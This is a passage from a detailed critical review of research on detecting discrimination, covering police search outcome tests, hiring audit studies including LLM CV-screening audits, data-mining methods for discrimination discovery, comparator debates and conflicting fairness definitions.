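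*The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (Yuan and Ye, 2026) extends the threshold test using the "veil of darkness", the idea that officers find it harder to see someone's race after sunset. It assumes that around twilight each group's risks are the same in daylight and darkness, and that officers' thresholds are no higher in the dark. In simulations, it found more of the biased police precincts than the ordinary threshold test, but estimated the thresholds less accurately. Yuan and Ye built both assumptions into the simulated data, so the simulations can't show how well the test works if an assumption fails, for example because different people are on the streets after dark.

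Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler solution, the robust outcome test. It indicates discrimination only if police search a group more often and find contraband on its members less often. The test is valid if one group's share of the people at each risk level only rises or only falls as the risk of carrying contraband rises. Suppose this condition holds and police apply the same risk threshold to both groups but search one more often. That group must then have the higher risks, so searches of its members should succeed more often. If they succeed less often, police must be using a lower threshold for that group.

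In data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions, Gaebler and Goel found that this condition approximately held. They then applied both tests to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. The robust test indicated discrimination against black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. The ordinary outcome test indicated discrimination against white people, relative to black people, in about a third of the agencies, a result Gaebler and Goel consider implausible given earlier research.

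The robust test is often inconclusive, especially when the groups' average risks are far apart. It would be inconclusive for black and white drivers in the original I-95 data, because their hit rates were almost equal. It also doesn't measure how much discrimination there is or show whether a lower threshold comes from prejudice or an honest mistake about risk.

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, applied the robust test to peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes the papers it rejects, so they could follow both accepted and rejected papers. Among 10,416 borderline papers, those without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than others with the same reviewer scores. If the conference held these papers to a higher standard, both the accepted and the rejected ones should have later done better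 than their counterparts, for example in citations. Across 27 comparisons, including ones by country and gender, the researchers found no reliable sign of a higher standard.

But the gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors were identifiable from a preprint and only 0.2 points for the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the people making the final decisions may have treated a famous institution as a sign of quality. If they judged accurately how strong a sign it was, an outcome test could miss this, because borderline papers from both groups would do equally well.

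### Sending matched applicants

In an audit study, the researcher creates the applicants. The usual measures are the gross and net rates of discrimination. Suppose 100 pairs of testers apply for jobs, and employers favour the majority tester in 15 pairs, the minority tester in 5, and neither in the other 80. The gross rate is 15%, and the net rate is 15% − 5% = 10%.

The gross rate includes cases in which an employer with one vacancy chose arbitrarily between two equal candidates. The net rate allows for this by treating the 5 pairs that favoured the minority tester as a measure of chance. It understates discrimination against the minority if some employers do prefer minority applicants, because their choices cancel out discrimination elsewhere.

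The net rate is also a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. If chance alone decided the 20 unequal pairs, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. A split of 40 to 30 gives the same net rate but could easily be due to chance. Romei and Ruggieri cite a review of more than 30 American employment audits, in which net rates ranged from 2% to 38% for black testers compared with white testers.

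Human testers are expensive, so researchers often use only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can distort the result. Testers also know the purpose of the study and may behave accordingly. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) avoided both problems by sending nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs in reply to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. The researchers chose names that were distinctively white or black in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not recognize them as black names, even though they were much more common among black babies. They usually answered each advertisement with two stronger and two weaker CVs, and put a black name on one of each.

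CVs with white-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 sent, and CVs with black-sounding names about one for every 15. Romei and Ruggieri give the callback rates as 10.08% and 6.70%, probably from an earlier version of the article, but the published version gives 9.65% and 6.45%. In both sets of figures, the rate for white-sounding names is about 50% higher.

Romei and Ruggieri make a more serious mistake when they class audits as quasi-experiments and write that these can show only correlations. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so the names caused the gap, even though the researchers did not control who else applied. It is less certain what the names conveyed. Employers might have taken them as signs of social class, for example, although Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between callbacks and the education of mothers who chose each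 name.

The economist James Heckman, partly in work with Peter Siegelman, objected that two groups of testers may be equal on average but differ in how much their unmatched traits vary. Suppose these traits follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point for white testers and 0.8 for black testers. If employers hire people who are at least one point above average, they will hire 16% of the white testers and 11% of the black testers while applying the same standard to both. If the standard is one point below average, the rates are 84% and 89%, and the gap reverses. The problem also affects tests that use CVs, because employers may assume that ability varies more among applicants with one kind of name than another.

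David Neumark found a way to correct for differences between groups in how much hidden traits vary. This requires varying the quality of the CVs. If a qualification is worth the same in both groups, it should affect callbacks less in the group whose hidden traits vary more. The analyst can therefore estimate the difference in variation by comparing the qualification's effect in each group. With Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, this correction increased the estimated discrimination against black applicants. But if employers discount black applicants' qualifications out of prejudice, the analyst will mistake that prejudice for a difference in variation.

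Stronger CVs with white names got nearly 30% more callbacks than weaker ones, but the increase for black names was not statistically significant, according to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials. If employers were practising simple statistical discrimination, better information about applicants should have narrowed the gap instead. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that neither this theory nor the other existing models explained their results well.

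Later studies have been large enough to compare employers. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters reanalysed three CV experiments and found little discrimination in most jobs but heavy discrimination in a few. With Evan Rose, they then sent about 84,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and published the results in 2022. Black names reduced the chance of a reply by about 2 percentage points, and a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. Unlike an average for the whole labour market, these differences between companies can help a regulator decide whom to investigate.

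### Testing AI hiring tools

Audits of AI models are cheap and avoid the problem of badly matched testers, because researchers can give a model the same CV many times and change only the name. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomized names and other details. The models generally gave women higher scores than comparable men, and black men lower scores than comparable white men. These differences could change the chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

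In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks compared CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring black over white candidates and women over men.

The two studies disagree about black men, and both tested models that newer ones have replaced. An employer therefore needs to test the model it uses, with its own instructions and job descriptions. This test covers only part of the hiring process, because a recruiter may override the model or see only the candidates it ranks highest.

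### Votes on a game show

Laboratory experiments can help separate motives. In the Israeli trust game, students sent less money to partners of Asian or African origin, perhaps because they disliked them or because they expected less back. Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy also ran a version in which the partner could not return any money. The difference disappeared, which suggests that mistrust rather than dislike was the cause.

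Levitt looked for a similar contrast in the votes on *The Weakest Link*, where the players build up a shared prize and the last two compete for it. Levitt analysed the votes separately for the early, middle and late rounds, allowing for how well each player had done. Romei and Ruggieri describe the patterns that each motive should produce:

| Motive | Early rounds | Middle rounds | Late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
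| No discrimination | Votes spread evenly | Votes against weak players | Votes against strong players |
| Taste-based | Extra votes against the group | Extra votes against the group | Extra votes against the group |
| Statistical | Extra votes against the group | Votes follow performance | Votes follow performance |

Players who discriminate statistically should stop once they have seen how well the others answer. If they still think a group is weak near the end, they should want to keep its members as easy opponents. Players who dislike the group have no such reason to change. Levitt's results were consistent with statistical discrimination against Hispanic players and taste-based discrimination against older ones.

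Producers choose the contestants, and the contestants know that viewers will see their votes. Someone who would refuse a black tenant in private may avoid voting against a black player on television, so we can infer little about the housing market from a lack of discrimination on the show. Romei and Ruggieri use "internal validity" for the difficulty of applying an experiment's result to other people, but the usual term is external validity. Internal validity concerns whether the researcher has correctly identified the cause within the study.

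### Doctors' knowledge and past discrimination

In their study of doctors' diagnoses, Balsa and colleagues used data on 11,664 patients and covered depression and diabetes as well as high blood pressure. They first estimated how diagnosis depended on a patient's symptoms (S), minority race (R) and other characteristics. In simplified form, the model was

Pr(diagnosis) = F(d₁S + d₂R + …)

where F turns the total into a probability. They then added θ, how common the disease was among similar people, which they estimated from national surveys and used to represent what doctors already knew:

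Pr(diagnosis) = F(d₁S + d₂R + d₃Sθ + d₄θ + d₅RS + …)

The term d₅RS accounts for the possibility that doctors interpret the same symptoms differently in minority patients, perhaps because they communicate less well with those patients. For high blood pressure, d₂ falls by 75% between the two models, a drop that researchers usually attribute to statistical discrimination.

Romei and Ruggieri object that biased diagnoses could distort θ. Suppose, for example, that 40% of a group have a disease, but past discrimination led doctors to miss a quarter of the cases, so the recorded rate is 30%. A symptom occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of those without it. A patient with the symptom has a 73% chance of having the disease, but a doctor who relies on the recorded rate will calculate 63%. If the doctor diagnoses the disease only when the calculated chance is above 70%, the patient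 goes undiagnosed and the recorded rate stays too low, even though the doctor reasoned correctly from that rate.

This criticism is the survey's best example of the benefit of combining disciplines. Economists would call the doctor's reasoning statistical discrimination, while an analyst who knows the sociological idea of a vicious cycle would also ask what caused the disease rates. In statistical terms, θ may introduce included-variable bias.

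Romei and Ruggieri write that the second model fits better as a consequence of this bias, but they offer no evidence that the disease rates were biased. Whether they were depends on how the surveys collected the data. A survey can avoid repeating past doctors' mistakes by measuring people's blood pressure instead of asking about earlier diagnoses.

They also miss a problem with the 75% figure. In the first model, d₂ is the effect of race for patients in general. In the second, the term d₅RS makes d₂ the effect only for patients without the symptom. The drop from one value to the other therefore doesn't show how much of the disparity is explained by doctors' knowledge, even if the disease rates are accurate.

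## Data mining methods and the survey's use in fairness research

Outcome tests and audits start from a suspicion about a particular group and a particular decision. Discrimination discovery is for an analyst who has a large set of decision records but doesn't know which groups or decisions to examine. A bank might treat women and men alike overall while making it hard for older women to get car loans. A computer can check every such combination of characteristics, even when there are millions.

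### Searching records for rules

The method that Romei and Ruggieri describe first was developed at their own university. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, explain it in full. A program extracts rules of the form

A, B → C

where A is a protected group, B is a context and C is an unfavourable decision. In the survey's example, A is being black, B is wanting a loan for a new car, and C is a refusal. The rule's confidence is the share of people fitting A and B who receive decision C. The analyst divides it by the confidence of the same rule without A:

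extended lift = confidence(A, B → C) ÷ confidence(B → C)

If a bank denies 30% of all applicants for new-car loans but 60% of the black applicants among them, the extended lift is 2. The analyst chooses the value at which a rule starts to count as discriminatory.

The same lift can correspond to very different gaps between the protected group and other applicants, because the overall rate includes the protected group. If black applicants make up a tenth of the new-car applicants, the bank denied about 27% of the others. If they make up half, the bank denied none of the others, and the lift cannot exceed 2.

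Ruggieri and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 records of German bank customers with a good or bad credit rating. They found 1.45 million rules that involved a protected group and were supported by at least 1% of the records. With a minimum of 0.3%, they found 20 million. Some of the most striking rules are based on very few people. All three older women who were not single and wanted a used car had bad ratings, a rate six times the average for people buying used cars. Another rule has a lift of 9 because, among 18 people with large savings and a few years in their jobs, the only two with bad ratings were both over 52.

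Later versions of the method test each rule for statistical significance. This is not enough with so many rules, because a million tests at the 5% level could produce around 50,000 false alarms. A rule found this way is a reason to investigate, preferably with new data.

An analyst can also use rules when the records leave out race. In an example from Ruggieri and colleagues, 95% of people from one New York neighbourhood get a bad credit rating, compared with 25% in the whole city, and census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are black. If applicants have the same racial mix as residents, which can't be confirmed from the census, then 80 of every 100 applicants from the neighbourhood are black. Only 5 of the 100 have a good rating, so even if all 5 are black, 75 of the 80 black applicants have a bad one. That is 94%, more than three times the rate for the whole city.

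### Comparing a person with similar people

Romei and Ruggieri acknowledge two weaknesses in rule mining. A rule pools people whose qualifications may differ greatly, so many rules have an innocent explanation. The rules also overlap, and a long list of them doesn't show the overall pattern of who suffers discrimination.

In 2011, Binh Thanh Luong, Ruggieri and Franco Turini proposed a remedy modelled on situation testing, which sends out matched pairs of human testers. Their method looks for matches in existing records. Suppose a bank has rejected a woman's application. The analyst finds the four women and the four men whose applications were most like hers. If the bank rejected three of the women and one of the men, the difference in rejection rates is 75% − 25% = 50 percentage points. When the difference exceeds a chosen limit, the analyst labels her as discriminated against. After doing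 this for every rejected woman, the analyst trains an ordinary classifier, a program that learns to predict labels, to describe what the women labelled as discriminated against have in common, which provides the overall picture that a list of rules lacks.

Four neighbours on each side are too few to rule out chance. If the four denials had fallen at random among the eight people, at least three would have gone to women 24% of the time. Thirty neighbours would give stronger evidence, but the most distant ones may not be very similar to the complainant.

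The result also depends on how the analyst measures similarity. The usual formula averages the differences between two people over all recorded characteristics. For a category such as occupation, the difference is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For a number such as salary, it is the gap between their values divided by the range in the data. A different occupation therefore counts as much as the gap between the highest and lowest salaries, unless the analyst changes the weights.

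### The dispute over the comparator

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to this kind of comparison altogether. According to Álvarez and Ruggieri's *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024), she argues that race shapes nearly every part of a person's life, so comparing two people who are alike except for skin colour misses most of what race does. She is also suspicious of attempts to measure a causal effect of race.

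Álvarez and Ruggieri accept the criticism of the usual comparator but defend causal models. Their example is a university that grants tenure based only on the number of publications. Clara and Mike each have 12 papers and are refused tenure, so Clara's discrimination claim fails if she is compared with Mike. But Clara is a mother, and research suggests that parenthood reduces female academics' working time more than male academics'. If motherhood reduced Clara's output by about six papers, the right comparator may be Vincent, who has 18 papers and got tenure.

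Mike is a *ceteris paribus* comparator, who matches Clara in everything except sex. Vincent is a *mutatis mutandis* comparator, whose other characteristics reflect what Clara's might have been without the effects of her sex. Álvarez and Ruggieri say they don't claim that either is better, but in a later paper they call the *mutatis mutandis* comparison "clearly preferred" for anyone who sees the protected trait as a social construct.

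Their reply answers only part of the objection. They no longer hold everything else fixed, but they still treat sex or race as something an analyst can switch in a model, using equations to trace the effects. The result also depends on the size of the adjustment. If motherhood had reduced Clara's output by two papers instead of six, the comparator would have 14, and we don't know whether the university would have given him tenure.

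The comparison with Mike shows whether the university applied its rule equally to men and women, while the comparison with Vincent shows whether the rule passes on a disadvantage that arose elsewhere. The second is closer to a claim of indirect discrimination, and the university could respond by trying to justify the rule. Economists face the same choice of comparator when they decide whether to control for job grade in a wage regression.

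### Counterfactual situation testing

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, turned the adjusted comparator into a method for searching records. For a woman who applies for a loan, it works like this:

1. The analyst writes a causal model, a set of equations for how sex affects salary and savings and how these affect each other.
2. From the woman's own figures, the analyst works out the part of her salary and savings that the model doesn't attribute to sex, then changes her sex to male and recalculates both.
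3. The analyst finds the women most like her as she is, and the men most like her male counterpart.
4. The analyst subtracts the men's denial rate from the women's and checks whether chance could explain the difference.

Their first dataset is artificial, with 5,000 loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. Being female lowers an applicant's salary by $15,000 on average and also reduces the account balance. The bank ignores sex and approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. With 15 people in each comparison group, the new method flagged 288 women. Ordinary situation testing flagged 55, all of whom were among the 288. The averages for the other 233 show where the extra cases come from:

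| Comparison group | Salary | Balance | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women like the complainant | $86,332 | $24,734 | 92% |
| Men like the complainant | $85,911 | $24,790 | 99% |
| Men like her male counterpart | $96,898 | $28,677 | 5% |

Men with similar finances did slightly worse than these women, so the bank was not treating the women less favourably because of their sex. The new method flagged the women because of the pay penalty that Alvarez and Ruggieri had built into the data. A real bank might defend its formula by arguing that salary and savings predict repayment.

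The bank's formula ignored sex, so ordinary situation testing shouldn't have flagged anyone for direct discrimination. It flagged the 55 women because their matches were imperfect. On average, the women in these comparison groups scored about $224,800 on the bank's formula, just below the cutoff, and the men scored about $227,900, just above it. An analyst who uses the method on real records should check whether the male and female neighbours differ in ways that could explain the result, especially for borderline applicants.

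The second dataset contains 21,790 real applicants to American law schools, with an invented rule for admission to a top school based on grades and test scores. With groups of 15, the new method flagged 256 non-white applicants and the ordinary one 33. For sex, the new method flagged 78 women and the ordinary one 77. The two methods differ here only in which men they compare each woman with, so the similar counts suggest that changing an applicant's sex in this causal model made little difference to their grades and scores.

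Alvarez and Ruggieri also flagged 130 non-white women for intersectional discrimination, by treating non-white women as a single group, but only 8 for multiple discrimination, which required separate evidence on race and on sex. They take this as support for legal scholars who fear that courts miss intersectional cases. Requiring two separate findings does exclude most of these women. But the 130 are 7.1% of non-white women, and the method flagged 7.3% of all non-white applicants for race alone. The result is therefore little evidence of a distinct harm to non-white women beyond the effect of race.

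Finding more cases doesn't mean a method is more accurate, because neither dataset contains an independent record of who suffered discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that no causal model can be established as the correct one, and they treat the model as a view of the problem agreed on by the people involved. Opposing sides in a court case would probably propose different models.

### Building models that do not discriminate

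Discrimination prevention starts from the worry that a program trained on past decisions will learn past prejudices. If employers have kept pregnant women out of certain jobs, a program that learns from their records may do the same. Romei and Ruggieri list four strategies, which an analyst can combine:

| What the analyst changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The training data | Give some past decisions more weight than others |
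| The learning algorithm | Take group membership into account when choosing the questions in a decision tree |
| The finished model | Change the decisions at the ends of some of the tree's branches |
| The predictions | Change decisions about borderline cases |

Deleting race or sex from the data doesn't prevent discrimination, because other characteristics can stand in for them. In the New York example, a model that uses only the neighbourhood would still deny most of the black applicants who live there. Deletion also makes discrimination harder to correct. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, argues that an algorithm needs the protected trait during training to control for discrimination, but that the finished model should not use it to make decisions.

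Changing borderline predictions conflicts with that advice. In one version, protected applicants near the cutoff get a favourable decision and other applicants near it get an unfavourable one. Two people with the same score would then receive different decisions because of their group, which looks like direct discrimination against the person outside the protected group. Romei and Ruggieri explain both direct discrimination and affirmative action early in the survey, but they don't ask whether this technique would be lawful.

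### How later work used the survey

Žliobaitė recommends the survey for background and for its coverage of several disciplines, but notes that it gives only a brief overview of discrimination measures and does not analyse or compare them. This criticism is largely fair. Romei and Ruggieri report that the choice of measure strongly affects which rules rank highest, and that the measures favoured in the United States and the EU disagree most, but they don't work through an example or advise readers which measure to choose. Žliobaitė's own review compares the measures and makes recommendations.

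*Mutatis Mutandis* draws on the survey's legal background, citing it for the definition of discrimination and for the point that statistical tools can provide only prima facie evidence. Unlike the survey, though, Álvarez and Ruggieri limit discrimination to groups that the law protects. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, they cite the survey when they treat any decision that favours the complainant as affirmative action. The survey, however, distinguishes affirmative action, which aims to help disadvantaged groups, from favouritism, which has no such justification.

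Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Trust Fair-AI?*, cite the survey twice, in passing, for the history of fairness measures and for the term "grounds of discrimination". Ruggieri co-wrote the survey, this paper and both papers on comparators, so these papers' citations of the survey are weak evidence of its influence on other researchers.

### Error rates and conflicting definitions of fairness

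Most of the survey's measures compare the decisions that different groups receive. Fairness researchers soon began to compare error rates as well, which requires knowing what happened after each decision. The best-known case is COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly rated high-risk differed by race. Yet the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

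Both findings can be true if one group reoffends more often. Suppose a tool rates 100 people from each of two groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People rated high-risk | 80 | 20 |
| Share of the high-risk who reoffend | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of the low-risk who reoffend | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

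A rating means the same in both groups, but someone in group 1 who will not reoffend is over six times as likely to get a high-risk rating. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published proofs in 2017 that such conflicts are generally unavoidable. One way to see this is the equation

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct, m is the share of reoffenders the tool doesn't rate high-risk, and f is the share of non-reoffenders it does rate high-risk. If p differs between two groups, then v, m and f can't all be the same for both groups unless every high-risk rating is correct.

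The survey covers positive predictive value (v) as the hit rate of police searches. It came out before the results showing that equal hit rates can require unequal error rates, so a reader who relies on it alone would not learn this.

Error rates also depend on outcomes that are often unknown. A bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and a court can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Ruggieri and colleagues warn that developers often use the outcomes recorded in the training data instead. If past discrimination affected those outcomes, a model can pass a fairness test and still discriminate.

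### Did fairness research take up law and economics?

By 2023 there were more than 20 definitions of fairness, according to Ruggieri and colleagues, but very few studies of how well the definitions worked in practice. They also describe criticism from law, philosophy, and critical race and feminist studies that the field reduces fairness to improving a number. Álvarez and Ruggieri similarly object that two well-known papers on causal fairness don't discuss discrimination law or how anyone could use the results as evidence. These criticisms suggest that much of the field measured gaps without taking up the legal questions of who is comparable and what counts as a justification.

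Ruggieri and colleagues show that relying on one overall measure of fairness can hide or even create local disparities. They trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then corrected it so that it recognized high earners about equally well in every racial group nationwide. The correction created new gaps within some states. For example, Asian people in Connecticut had an advantage under the original model but a disadvantage under the corrected one. This is the reverse of the Berkeley admissions problem, because equal national figures hid unequal treatment within states. The average gap was 0.258 before any correction, 0.119 after the national correction, and 0.105 when the model was corrected separately for five groups of states.

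Economics has had some influence on fairness research. Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test builds on Becker's work, and researchers who use causal models now ask which factors to control for, as labour economists have long done. The legal idea of justification has had less influence. Even *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* concludes that a hiring procedure is unfair and needs correcting when race affects hiring only through a "legitimate business requirement" such as education. By that reasoning, the survey's haulage firm would have to correct for requiring a truck-driving licence, although the requirement is lawful.
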